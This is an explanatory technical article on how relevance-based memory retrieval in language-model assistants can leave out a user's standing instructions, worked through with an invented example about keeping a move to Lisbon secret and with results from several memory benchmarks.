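# How relevance-based memory retrieval can crowd out a user's standing instructions in language models

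## What a standing constraint is and how memory retrieval works

A large language model generates text in response to its context, which can include the latest request, earlier turns of the conversation, instructions from whoever runs the service, documents, and tool results. The context has a maximum size, called the context window. The model has no other access to the past, apart from what training left in its weights. Anyone who works with the same assistant for weeks will eventually produce more history than fits. Developers therefore attach a memory store, a body of text outside the context from which software fetches a few items when a new request arrives. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of such systems, compares the context window to human working memory, which is small and immediately available.

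The software usually fetches whatever most resembles the request. This is a reasonable way to find facts, but a more doubtful way to find instructions that a user gives once and expects to last, because those instructions may have little in common with the requests they apply to.

### Standing constraints

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of instruction a "side constraint" and defines it as a requirement or preference, issued by the user, that governs how a system carries out a task and continues to apply to later responses and actions where it is relevant. An instruction passes the paper's test if removing it would leave the goal of the task intact but make different behaviour acceptable or preferred. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to email Sarah that he will be late, and to show him the draft before sending anything from now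 on. Without the rule about drafts, the assistant would still email Sarah, but it could do so without showing him the draft first. The constraint holds until the user revises or revokes it, or its scope ends.

Wang and colleagues limit their definition to a single session. A standing constraint has the same definition without that limit, because users expect some instructions to still apply after a chat ends. Wang and colleagues' five categories are unchanged here, and the examples in the table paraphrase theirs.

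| Category | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the system may do, tool calls included | Draft emails, but leave the sending to the user |
| Information | What content it may put into outputs or pass to tools | Never include the user's name in a reply |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web first, even for familiar questions |
| Preference | Which of several equally valid answers it picks | Metric units, not imperial |
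| Output | Checkable surface features of a response | Write every number as a word |

The categories don't show how serious a breach is. Giving a height in feet to a user who asked for metric units is a nuisance, while an email sent to the wrong person can't be taken back. A constraint can also make a system less cautious. One of the Action examples is a user's order not to ask for confirmation before running commands, and an assistant that loses this instruction becomes more careful than its user wanted.

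Unlike a constraint, a fact such as "I am moving to Lisbon in June" forbids nothing by itself. But people often give instructions in the form of facts. Most colleagues would hear "My team doesn't know yet" as a request to keep quiet. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models act on earlier remarks without a reminder, builds scenarios from such facts. In one, a user mentions that a cello is in the trunk of the car and, many turns later, writes that he has arrived. *TriggerBench* treats the first remark as a latent constraint and the arrival as its trigger, the later event to which the constraint applies. Wang and colleagues are stricter and exclude background facts unless they imply a rule for the assistant's behaviour. "My team doesn't know yet" probably does imply one, but software that has to decide this will sometimes miss a rule or infer one that isn't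 there.

Standing constraints differ from preferences by degree, since Wang and colleagues' definition allows preferences to count as constraints. "I like short emails" is a plain preference, and a long email violates no constraint if the subject needs the length. "I'd rather my team heard about the move from me" is harder to classify. The wording is mild, but an assistant that told the team would cause the same harm that an outright ban is meant to prevent. Mild wording is therefore weak evidence that an assistant can set an instruction aside. Wang and colleagues treat strength of wording as separate from type of constraint, and test their example constraints both with and without an opening that marks them as important.

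A task goal is what the user wants done, and it expires when the work is finished. "Draft the planning update" is a goal. "Leave my move out of this update" is a borderline case, because it limits behaviour but only for one document. Wang and colleagues prompt a small model to pick constraints out of a conversation by checking whether each instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. This one would not, so the small model should discard it. Yet a user who says this about one weekly update presumably doesn't want the move in the next one either, so the criterion, applied literally, discards an instruction whose reason still holds.

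### One memory cycle

In an invented example, a user who leads a small team writes to her assistant on day 1, "Don't tell my team about my move to Lisbon until I say so." This is an Information constraint, and only she can end it. Over the next weeks, she and the assistant work out the practical details of the move, and on day 20 she asks for a planning update for the team.

Between those two messages the assistant's memory goes through the same cycle many times. Du writes the cycle in two lines:

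$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$, the system receives an input $x_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, $M_t$ is the memory store, $\mathcal{R}$ is the operation that reads from it, and $g_t$ represents the active goals. The second line is the update $\mathcal{U}$, which also uses feedback from the environment, $o_t$, and any reward signal, $r_t$. In the first line, the store appears only inside $\mathcal{R}$, so a constraint in $M_t$ can affect the action only if $\mathcal{R}$ returns it or the input or goals repeat it.

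The cycle begins with writing to memory. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, compare three common methods. The system can store raw conversation three turns at a time, have a model extract separate facts from each session, or have the model compress each session into one paragraph. The second and third methods produce self-written notes, which are in the model's words rather than the user's. In the extraction prompt Yuan and colleagues use, the model has to label each fact as an event, preference, relationship, plan, personal detail or opinion, and there is no label for an instruction. These labels suit the conversations between two people that the prompt was meant for, but they would be a poor fit for day 1 in the Lisbon case, where the model would have to file an instruction as a preference or a plan.

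Some systems also compare new facts with stored ones at this stage. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes how mem0, a widely used open-source memory framework, does this. For each new fact, the system looks up the five most similar facts in the store, and a model decides whether to add, update or delete a fact, or do nothing. Similarity therefore affects what stays in the store even before the system retrieves memories to answer a request.

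Next, a text encoder converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with related meanings should get embeddings that point in similar directions. The encoder that Yuan and colleagues use produces 1,536 numbers per text. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system built around linked notes. The model adds keywords, tags and a short description to each stored exchange, and the system encodes these together with the original words. The embedding therefore depends on the model's commentary as well as on what the user wrote.

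When a request comes in, the same encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system compares that vector with every vector in the store. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a request with vector $e_q$ and a stored item with vector $e_i$, it is

$$s_{q,i} = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{|e_q|\,|e_i|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. Dividing by both vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

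Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first number measures how much a text is about a person's news and the second measures how much it is about scheduling work, although the dimensions of real embeddings don't have such clear labels. The request for a planning update gets the vector (3, 4), a note that a handover is needed because of the move gets (4, 3), and the day-1 instruction gets (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5.

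$$s_{\text{note}} = \frac{3\cdot 4 + 4\cdot 3}{5 \cdot 5} = 0.96 \qquad\qquad s_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{3\cdot 5 + 4\cdot 0}{5\cdot 5} = 0.60$$

Doubling the note to (8, 6) would leave its score at 0.96.

The system then sorts the items by score and copies the best $k$ into the context, a method called top-k retrieval. Yuan and colleagues describe its cosine form as the default in most deployed memory systems. They set $k$ to 5; Xu and colleagues mostly use 10. $k$ is kept small because longer contexts are more expensive and slower to process. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about very long conversations, Xu and colleagues report an average of 16,910 tokens (word fragments) per question when the model reads the whole conversation, compared with 1,216 for A-MEM with GPT-4o. Plain top-k retrieval has no minimum score, so an item scoring 0.60 is included unless $k$ other items score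 higher. Crowding out happens when a constraint that is still valid is excluded in this way.

In the last step, the model answers the question using the retrieved entries. In Yuan and colleagues' prompt, these entries appear under a heading, followed by the question and a request for a concise, accurate answer based on them. The layout doesn't distinguish entries that report information from those that forbid something.

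By day 20 of the Lisbon case, the store holds many notes on the handover and the schedule. The system retrieves only the five highest-scoring entries, and five of these notes score higher than the instruction, so the instruction is left out. One of the five is "Handover needed because of the move to Lisbon." The model writes a competent update telling the team that responsibilities will shift in June because their manager is moving to Lisbon.

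The instruction is still in the store, word for word, and every note the model used was accurate. If the user had asked, "What did I tell you to keep from my team?", the search would very likely have found it. Zhang and colleagues borrow two terms from psychology for this contrast. Retrospective memory is recalling something in answer to a question, and prospective memory is acting on something at the right later moment without being asked. Most tests of memory systems measure retrospective memory.

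Yuan and colleagues' results are of that kind, and they make retrieval look fairly good. Averaged over the three ways of writing, the model answered 73.4% of LoCoMo questions correctly with cosine top-k, 57.1% with keyword search, and 77.2% with a combination of both in which a second model reordered the candidates. Under cosine search, only 21 to 26% of the retrieved entries were relevant, which need not be a fault when a single entry answers the question. Wrong answers were more often due to the search supplying too little information (16 to 21% of all questions) than to the model misusing what it had (5 to 8%). The study covers one model and one benchmark, with other models as judges. More importantly, each of its questions gives the search something to look for, whereas a request for a planning update contains no hint that a secret exists.

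A constraint can be lost through compaction as well as retrieval. In compaction, which Wang and colleagues study, a summary replaces older context and may keep the task but drop the constraint. Some systems also keep part of their memory in the context permanently, and items there don't need to rank highly to be included.

### The anti-drift problem

The anti-drift problem is to keep a model's behaviour within the constraints its user has not withdrawn, while its memory grows.

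"Anti-drift" is a convenient label with no established technical meaning in research on language-model memory. Two papers use the term or a variant of it, but for things unrelated to a user's instructions. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of changes in a model's persona during long coding sessions, uses it to tag a model with a negative drift score. *Frame Context Packing and Drift Prevention in Next-Frame-Prediction Video Diffusion Models* (2025) uses "anti-drifting sampling" as the name of a method that counters the loss of image quality as a video gets longer.

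The word "drift" is ambiguous on its own. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses "context drift" for responses that move away from the preferences, instructions or constraints the user originally gave, which is the closest meaning to the Lisbon case. Constraint drift is narrower and means a fall in compliance over time with a standing constraint that the user has not changed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "memory drift" for stored knowledge that gradually departs from the truth, for instance through repeated summarising. The Lisbon case is different because the notes were all true. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" for cases where the right information is in the context but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. Better retrieval does not fix state drift, whereas in the Lisbon case the instruction never reached the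 context.

An item's rank for a given request is one plus the number of items that score higher. New notes can raise that number but cannot lower it. Unless something deletes or rewrites older notes, the day-1 instruction's rank for the planning update can only stay the same or get worse as the memory grows, even though its own score on day 20 is exactly what it would have been on day 1.

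## Why similarity search misses constraints that apply

The day-1 instruction's rank gets worse as the store grows, but its score for the planning update was already low because cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are. The user needed the assistant to notice that her instruction limits what it may write in reply to her request, and cosine similarity doesn't measure that.

### Relevance and applicability

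An item is relevant to a request if it resembles the request, and embedding similarity is a measure of relevance in this sense. A constraint is applicable to a request if it rules out some of the answers the request invites. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Locomo-Plus*, supply half of a formal definition. They treat a constraint $c$ as something that narrows the set of valid answers to

$$\mathcal{A}_c = \{a \mid a \text{ is consistent with } c\}$$

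Let $\mathcal{A}_q$ be the answers that would be reasonable for a request $q$ if the user had never stated the constraint. The constraint is then applicable when at least one of those answers breaks it:

$$\mathcal{A}_q \not\subseteq \mathcal{A}_c$$

Someone announcing a handover in a planning update has reason to explain it, and the move to Lisbon is one natural explanation. An update that gives this explanation is in $\mathcal{A}_q$ but not in $\mathcal{A}_c$, so the instruction applies.

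A constraint can also be relevant without being applicable. If the user asks which districts of Lisbon are quiet, the day-1 instruction shares the subject and would probably score well, but it doesn't restrict the reply, because only she will read it. The instruction applies on day 20 because the team will read the update, and comparing the subjects of the two texts doesn't reveal who the readers will be.

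*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), a paper on storing facts, describes similarity as a measure of "aboutness". It points out that similarity comes in degrees while correctness does not, so a ranked list has no natural cutoff. The same problem arises with constraints, because an update either reveals the move or it doesn't, and a similarity score of 0.41 can't determine which.

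Some constraints resemble the requests they apply to more than others do. "Show me the draft before sending anything" resembles most of the requests it applies to, since they tend to be about emails. "Write every number as a word" applies to requests about recipes, train times and budgets, but does not particularly resemble any of them. Constraints on form are perhaps the hardest for similarity search to find, because they can apply to nearly any request, whatever its topic.

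### The argument

The case against relying on similarity search has three premises:

1. Retrieval ranks stored items by their resemblance to the request.
2. A trigger need not resemble the constraint that applies to it.
3. Retrieval returns a limited number of items, and others may resemble the trigger more.

Retrieval can therefore leave out a constraint that applies. The table illustrates this with a fuller set of invented scores for the Lisbon case. It lists the instruction and the five best matches for the planning update on day 20.

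| Stored item | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|
| Topics for the next planning update | 0.78 |
| Handover schedule for May and June | 0.74 |
| Who covers client calls from June | 0.71 |
| Handover needed because of the move to Lisbon | 0.69 |
| Project deadlines before the summer break | 0.66 |
| "Don't tell my team about my move to Lisbon until I say so." | 0.41 |

With $k = 5$, the system returns the five notes and omits the instruction, even if 0.41 is not a low score in absolute terms. *CALMem* (2026) describes a memory system for chat assistants with defaults of five results and a minimum cosine similarity of 0.4. Under those settings, the instruction would pass the minimum but still be omitted because the five notes score higher. If the store had held only four project notes, the system would have returned the instruction with the same score.

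Most current systems, including elaborate ones, rely on similarity ranking to find memories. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, examined designs that search plain vectors, follow links in a graph, or let a model plan several searches. In each, reaching a stored memory requires at least one similarity comparison. These designs assume what the paper calls the retrieval hypothesis, that a relevance score computed from a request can recover any memory necessary to answer it. Running a full language model over every stored memory would satisfy the hypothesis trivially, but it would lose the efficiency that makes retrieval attractive, so they take the hypothesis to be about efficient similarity scores.

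A search can also miss a relevant memory because other memories rank above it. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors in memory systems to their causes, describes a recurring pattern in which broad memories about the same person or topic outrank the specific one that matters. In one case, the store held the fact that a man called Calvin had recently got a Ferrari, but the search returned vague memories about vehicles and about Calvin. That search failed even though the question and the missed fact shared a subject, and a constraint is at a greater disadvantage when it applies to a request about something else.

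The premise about resemblance needs the most evidence. It is easy to show that a trigger can differ from its constraint, but much harder to show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### LoCoMo-Plus

Li, Guo and colleagues built LoCoMo-Plus, published in February 2026, to test cases where a user's question doesn't resemble the earlier remark that bears on it. In one example, a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a popular new TV series. The user isn't asking for a fact, and an assistant without the earlier remark could reasonably say yes.

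To build the dataset, the team had language models write short dialogues that imply a person's state, goal or values, or a cause that matters later, and people kept the ones worth remembering. Models then wrote a later question for each dialogue. Answering it properly depends on the dialogue, but its wording does not reveal the connection. The team measured the similarity between each dialogue and its question with BM25, a standard formula for keyword matching, and with an encoder called MPNet, and removed pairs that were too similar. After a second human check, they inserted the remaining pairs into the long conversations of LoCoMo, the benchmark of factual questions that Yuan and colleagues also used.

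GPT-4o writes the answers in every row below. The three embedding methods retrieve the five best-matching pieces of dialogue. Mem0, SeCom and A-MEM are memory systems that process the conversation before searching it.

| What GPT-4o receives | Factual questions (LoCoMo), % | Implied constraints (LoCoMo-Plus), % |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 63.0 | 21.1 |
| Embedding retrieval, ada-002 | 37.4 | 13.9 |
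| Embedding retrieval, small | 37.2 | 12.3 |
| Embedding retrieval, large | 45.3 | 15.6 |
| Mem0 | 57.2 | 15.8 |
| SeCom | 57.5 | 14.9 |
| A-MEM | 59.6 | 17.2 |

Every retrieval method does badly on LoCoMo-Plus, as the argument predicts, but retrieval can't explain most of the failures. GPT-4o also does badly when it is given the whole conversation, so no search can leave anything out. Its LoCoMo-Plus score is then 33% of its factual score, in the middle of the 26% to 37% range across all methods. Using retrieval instead lowers GPT-4o's LoCoMo-Plus score by 4 to 9 points.

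The scoring may account for part of this. A judge model marks whether the answer acknowledges or adapts to the earlier remark, which could count against a harmless answer that doesn't mention it. The rest presumably comes from the difficulty of noticing one relevant remark in a long conversation. LoCoMo-Plus also filters out the pairs that a search would find easily, so its scores don't measure how common the hard pairs are.

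Later systems have done better. *JustMem* (2026) reports 62.6% on the 401 questions of LoCoMo-Plus, compared with 31.7% for MemOS, the strongest of its baselines. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.8% for a system that stores each memory with its possible future uses. That figure looks fragile, since *Madeleine* (2026) reran the released code and got 51.9%. In the rerun, the ten retrieved passages included the one with the needed remark for 70.1% of the questions, so the system failed at least 18% of the questions even though the search had found the right passage.

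### TriggerBench

In TriggerBench, from June 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured both the similarities and how often each system retrieved the constraint. They take the idea of prospective memory from psychology, citing research that goes back to Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel in 1990. In psychology, it means remembering to do something you already intend to do, such as posting a letter when you pass a postbox. The parallel with an assistant is loose, because in most TriggerBench cases the user has only mentioned something and hasn't asked for a reminder.

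Between the constraint and its trigger, each case has several turns on other matters, which the paper calls orthogonal thematic turns and which can be called filler. The model should respond to the trigger with a warning or reminder. The 488 scenarios belong to five groups:

- State-Tracking: something the user has left in a risky state, such as a shared screen.
- Temporal Grounding: a deadline or appointment.
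- Logical Adherence: a rule the user has set, such as a spending limit.
- Attention Recovery: a task the user interrupted and meant to resume.
- Safe Coding: a temporary shortcut in software that must not reach production.

Two checks guard against badly made cases. A model that sees only the constraint and the trigger must give the right warning, which shows that the case is solvable. A model that sees only the trigger must fail to guess the warning in five attempts, which shows that the constraint is necessary. The positive tasks, in which a warning is due, have a clean version and an overloaded version, which keeps the trigger word for word and adds another request. For example, a user who says he is about to open his banking site while still sharing his screen might also ask how long a rent payment takes to clear. Zhang and colleagues compare the resulting failures to dual-task interference,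 a psychology term for one task disrupting another.

In State-Tracking, Temporal Grounding and Attention Recovery, at least 94% of constraints share no content word with their triggers. The average embedding similarity between a constraint and its trigger is 0.46 to 0.49, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 among the filler turns. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such cohesive filler makes the constraint hard to find and similarity search highly ineffective.

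That conclusion does not follow from those two figures, because a search compares each stored turn with the trigger and never compares filler turns with one another. The ranking depends on whether the constraint is closer to the trigger than the filler is. Zhang and colleagues also report this comparison, and on average the constraint is about as close to the trigger as the filler is, or closer.

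| Group | Constraint to trigger | Filler to trigger | Constraint retrieved, clean trigger, % | Constraint retrieved, overloaded trigger, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Grounding | 0.464 | 0.473 | 56.6 | 15.4 |
| State-Tracking | 0.480 | 0.467 | 72.2 | 24.1 |
| Attention Recovery | 0.489 | 0.428 | 100.0 | 91.1 |
| Safe Coding | 0.553 | 0.456 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Logical Adherence | 0.627 | 0.516 | 95.5 | 69.9 |

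The last two columns show results for plain embedding retrieval with $k = 6$. Retrieval works worst in the two groups where the constraint and filler are about equally close to the trigger, and almost perfectly in the three groups where the constraint is clearly closer. This pattern is only rough evidence, because Zhang and colleagues measured similarity with one encoder and retrieved with another. The dialogues are also short, averaging 16 turns overall and only about 9 in Safe Coding, so six retrieved turns cover a large part of the conversation. In one Temporal Grounding case, a user mentions an anniversary toast at 4:45 and later, busy with camera files, asks what time it is. The search returned six of the twelve earlier turns, all about photography, and missed the toast.

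The overloaded column is closer to the Lisbon case. One vector represents the user's whole message, so an added request shifts that vector towards its own subject, and the constraint's retrieval rate in State-Tracking falls from 72.2% to 24.1%. When someone asks only for a planning update, the whole message is about the other subject and contains no clear trigger for the search to match.

In Logical Adherence, by contrast, the triggers test a rule and tend to repeat its words. For example, a user says that no single takeout order may cost more than 50 dollars, and two days later asks to order a sushi platter for 85 dollars. All but 5% of these pairs share a content word, and the search finds the rule in 95.5% of clean cases. So embedding retrieval can find constraints well when the request brings up the same subject. Some of these tasks also need a second remark, which says whether the rule's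 condition has been met, and the search finds that remark only 52.1% of the time.

Retrieval rates only partly determine the final scores. These are the results on the positive tasks when GPT-4.1 wrote every answer.

| What GPT-4.1 receives | Clean trigger, % | Overloaded trigger, % | All positive tasks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 73.4 | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Embedding retrieval | 68.9 | 27.9 | 48.4 |
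| A-MEM | 51.0 | 23.0 | 37.0 |
| Mem0 | 71.3 | 33.6 | 52.5 |
| Letta-Sim | 75.2 | 53.9 | 64.6 |

Embedding retrieval scores less than 7 points lower overall than providing the full conversation. Adding an extra request also halves the full-context score, so the model misses constraints that are in its context as well as those the search fails to retrieve. Letta-Sim, a simplified version of the Letta memory system, scores higher than the full conversation. It always keeps a small block of selected facts in the context, so those facts don't depend on a search.

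Much of the difficulty here comes from constraints that the user never states as instructions. In State-Tracking, GPT-4.1 with the whole conversation in context gave the right warning in 57.4% of clean cases. When Zhang and colleagues changed the user's first remark to include a general request for a heads-up, without hinting at the trigger, the model gave the right warning in every case. The Lisbon instruction is explicit, so a model would probably follow it more reliably than the average TriggerBench constraint once it was in the context. Failing to retrieve it would therefore matter more.

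### Separating retrieval from reasoning

LoCoMo-Plus and TriggerBench leave some doubt about whether the search or the model is at fault. Li, Du and colleagues designed the InMind benchmark, published in July 2026, to settle this. Each of its 125 tasks pairs a personal fact with a request, and connecting the two requires outside knowledge. For example, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, and the allergy matters because macarons contain almond flour. Another 38 sessions of conversation come between the fact and the request.

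If a system then gives the wrong answer, it may have failed to store the fact, the model may not know about almond flour, or the search may have failed to return the fact. InMind measures each of these separately. When asked directly about the fact, the six memory systems answered correctly in 76% to 100% of cases, so storage mostly worked. When given the fact along with the request, GPT-5-mini answered correctly in 84.0% of cases, so it usually had the knowledge. But when the systems had to retrieve the fact in response to the request, the fact reached the context in at most 12.0% of cases, and no system scored above 14.4%.

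This is the clearest evidence for the argument, but it doesn't show how the systems perform for the average user. Li, Du and colleagues began with 1,000 candidate tasks and discarded 700 because keyword matching or a small encoder called MiniLM found the fact too similar to the request. The score of 14.4% on the remaining tasks therefore measures performance only when the fact and the request don't resemble each other. The prompt that generated the candidates had forbidden the request to name the fact or an obvious synonym, yet 70% still had what the paper calls an obvious match. Requests that look nothing like the constraints they trigger may therefore be a minority, but they can matter a great deal when they involve allergies or drug interactions.

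### Prohibitions

Many standing constraints are prohibitions, and embeddings are known to handle negation poorly. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) that neural search models underperform on queries containing negation. A common test, NevIR, uses two contrasting queries and two documents, each answering a different query. A model passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time (*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, 2025).

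Newer encoders still have this problem. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tests search after adding edited documents with negated claims to a collection. On one of its five datasets, a ranking measure that rewards covering different parts of an answer fell by 0.13 for keyword search, but by 0.27 and 0.25 for two recent embedding models. On another dataset, the measure hardly changed for any of them. In a small example from *Optimized Text Embedding Models and Benchmarks for Amharic Passage Retrieval* (2025), an Amharic query and its negation retrieved the same passage with nearly identical scores.

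In the Lisbon case, the search probably misses the prohibition because the planning update is about a different subject, not because the encoder gives little weight to "don't". Such an encoder places "Don't tell my team about my move" close to "Tell my team about my move", so a request to announce the move would retrieve the prohibition. A search based on the planning update would also miss "Do tell my team about my move", which contains no negation.

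Negation is more likely to do harm when the user changes her mind. Suppose that on day 30 she writes, "You can tell my team about the move now." This message and the original ban are about almost the same thing but have opposite effects. If the encoder barely separates them, similarity scores won't reliably favor the newer one, and a system that retrieves only the ban would keep the secret longer than she wants. This is an inference, because the studies above test document search and text comparison rather than instructions in a memory store.

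### Improving the search

Retrieving more items can recover a missed constraint, but it may take a very large number of them. In the Lisbon table, $k = 6$ would have been enough if no other note scored above 0.41, but a real store might contain a hundred such notes. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) replayed long chat histories through an unmodified Mem0. The system never retrieved eighteen memories that it needed, and their median rank was 139 out of 291. To recover even half of them, it would have had to return nearly half the store for each request.

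Retrieving every memory above a minimum similarity score, instead of a fixed number of memories, has a similar problem. The eighteen missing memories had similarity scores between 0.45 and 0.60 but ranked from 15th to 296th, so no threshold picks them out reliably. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests when assistants should use what they remember, tried thresholds from 0.0 to 0.6. Higher thresholds excluded more memories that did not belong in the answer, but also more that would have improved it.

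Better embeddings help a little. Li, Du and colleagues ran each InMind system with MiniLM and again with an OpenAI model whose vectors are eight times as long. For all six systems, the larger model raised the share of cases in which the needed fact reached the context. A-MEM's share rose from 2.4% to 12.0%. A larger encoder has learned more associations, including the one between nuts and macarons. But it still turns each memory into a vector before the request exists, so the vector can't reflect that the day-1 instruction will later apply to a planning update. Placing the instruction near everything it might affect would mean placing it near most of the topics in the user's work.

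*Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that shares several authors with InMind, argues that having a model rewrite the request before searching cannot work in general. A model that reads "I'm thinking of getting a cat" would have to guess that the user keeps lilies, which are poisonous to cats, and also think of allergies, lease terms, travel plans and other pets. The possible hazards are endless, so a limited number of searches cannot cover them all. A-RAG, a system that lets a model plan up to fifteen search steps, scored only 7.2% on InMind with the larger encoder.

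The objection is weaker for standing constraints than for facts about lilies. Instructions have a recognisable form, so a system could run one fixed search with every request, such as a search for "instructions about what to share and with whom". That search would have a fair chance of finding the day-1 message whatever the request was about. *MemCog* (2026) offers some indirect support. In the system it describes, the model reasons about what might be worth looking up. Removing that step lowered the factual score on LoCoMo by only 0.35 points, but on a test of unprompted recall it cut the share of needed memories among the top five by 14.63 points. Once the user had given dozens of instructions, a system using a fixed search would still have to choose among them.

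Reranking starts with a fast search that produces a shortlist. A more capable model then reads each shortlisted item alongside the request and reorders the list. This can improve factual recall considerably. In *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026), adding this step raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 47.1% to 57.0%, though the gains on two versions of another benchmark were 2.8 and 0.6 points. But the reranker can only promote items already on the shortlist. In one InMind task, a user with high blood pressure asks about cold medicines, some of which are unsafe for him. MiniLM ranked the exchange that mentions his condition 54th out of 241, and keyword matching ranked it 178th, so a shortlist of fifty from either method would have left it out.

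*Jetriever* avoids the shortlist by having a model estimate, for every stored exchange, the probability that it contains personal information needed for a correct answer, including indirectly relevant information. This estimate is much closer to measuring whether an exchange applies to the request than whether it resembles it. The needed exchange ranked first in 84.8% of the InMind tasks and in the top five in 92.0%. MiniLM at its best ranked it in the top five in 2.4% of tasks, about the same as picking five exchanges at random. With the top five in the context, GPT-5-mini answered 76.0% of the requests correctly, compared with 84.0% when given the fact directly.

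The comparison favors *Jetriever* somewhat, because InMind had already removed the pairs that MiniLM and keyword matching could find. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the paper as modest and say they do not plan to submit it to a conference. The paper also tests facts rather than instructions. Even so, it shows that the failure comes from using similarity as the criterion, and that retrieval by another criterion can succeed. This approach costs more as the memory store grows. Judging 241 exchanges cost about 0.8 US cents per request, compared with about 3 cents on a second benchmark with an average of 1,258 conversations.

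The type of model also mattered. On 20 of the tasks, Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model, ranked the needed exchange in its top fifty 90% of the time but first only 40% of the time. It scored the exchange as potentially helpful, but gave similar scores to many others that might also help. Crowding out can therefore happen even under a better criterion than similarity if the scores are too close together.

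### Doing without retrieval

If similarity search is the weak point, a developer might remove it and put every stored memory in the context. According to *PersistBench*, the most widely deployed assistants with memory already do this. Their memories don't compete for a limited number of places, so retrieval can't crowd out a standing instruction, at least until the memories outgrow the context window.

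Even when a constraint is in the context, it still has to affect the answer. On LoCoMo-Plus, the eleven models that read whole conversations scored between 9.6% and 26.1%. GPT-5-mini reached 84.0% in an InMind control with the fact in its context, but that context held little besides the fact and the request, while the LoCoMo-Plus models had to pick one remark out of a long conversation. The LoCoMo-Plus models are also fairly old, and the best of them was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

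TriggerBench includes a newer model, GPT-5.2, which got 77.2% of the positive tasks right with the whole conversation in its context and no extended reasoning, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4.1. With high reasoning effort it got 94.9%, but it also gave warnings in more than half of the cases that needed none. Reasoning lets the model go back over the conversation and check which parts apply to the new message, which similarity search does not do.

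When Zhang and colleagues extended the conversations to about 40,000 tokens, the scores without retrieval fell to 85.5% for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort and 37.2% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 with embedding retrieval fell to 29.1%, so it still did worse with search than without it. For a model as capable as GPT-5.2, retrieving six turns from a conversation that would fit in its context probably does more harm than good. But weeks of work with the same assistant won't fit, so the developer has to choose what the model sees.

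## How a model's own linked notes take the available places

In the Lisbon case, all five places went to notes the model wrote. Four mechanisms could produce this result. The model writes many notes, while the user states a constraint once. The notes use the same vocabulary as the next request, because both concern the current work. Links between notes can bring in more of the model's notes. The notes that reach the context also shape the model's answers, which become new notes.

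Researchers have measured parts of each mechanism, but most of their experiments count failed tasks. An assistant can complete a task and still break a user's standing constraint, so these results are indirect evidence about whether constraints are followed.

### Many notes, one instruction

A system that saves something after every exchange keeps adding notes as it works, while the number of constraints grows only when the user states a new one. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents that saved a record of every completed task. Their stores grew from 100 records to 2,411, from 180 to 2,125, and from 100 to 1,300.

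Search time gives developers little reason to stop this growth. Xu and colleagues timed A-MEM's search at 0.31 microseconds with 1,000 notes and 3.70 microseconds with a million. In that test, they measured speed and storage but did not check whether the search still found the right note.

The growth is therefore measured, but its effect on a constraint has to be inferred. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of $n$ notes has a probability of 0.05 of scoring higher than the constraint for a given request. The constraint's expected rank is then

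$$E[\text{rank}] = 1 + 0.05\,n$$

The constraint ranks third on average with 40 notes and eleventh with 200. It ranks fifth with 80 notes, so with more than 80 its expected rank is outside the five available places. If linked notes fill three of those places, only two remain, and the constraint's expected rank is outside them with more than 20 notes.

Expected rank is only a rough guide, because the actual rank varies between requests. If the notes outrank the constraint independently, the number of notes above it follows a binomial distribution. The table shows the resulting chance that the constraint gets a place.

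| Notes in the store | Expected rank | Chance with five places open, % | Chance with two places open, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 99.7 | 73.6 |
| 40 | 3 | 95.2 | 39.9 |
| 80 | 5 | 62.9 | 8.6 |
| 200 | 11 | 2.6 | under 0.1 |

The percentages depend on the independence assumption, which real notes violate. Notes about the handover resemble one another, so a request close to one of them is close to most of them. The expected rank is the same without the assumption, because expected values add whether or not the events are related.

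In an extreme case, the 200 notes consist of 20 groups of ten near-copies, and either all ten notes in a group beat the constraint or none do. The expected rank is still 11, but the constraint now gets one of the five places whenever no group beats it. This happens with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, instead of 2.6%.

Clustering therefore makes omissions rarer on average but concentrates them in requests about the busiest subject. This doesn't help the user in the Lisbon case, because her instruction applies to those requests. If 30% of the notes outscored her instruction whenever she asked about planning, its expected rank would fall below fifth once there were fourteen notes.

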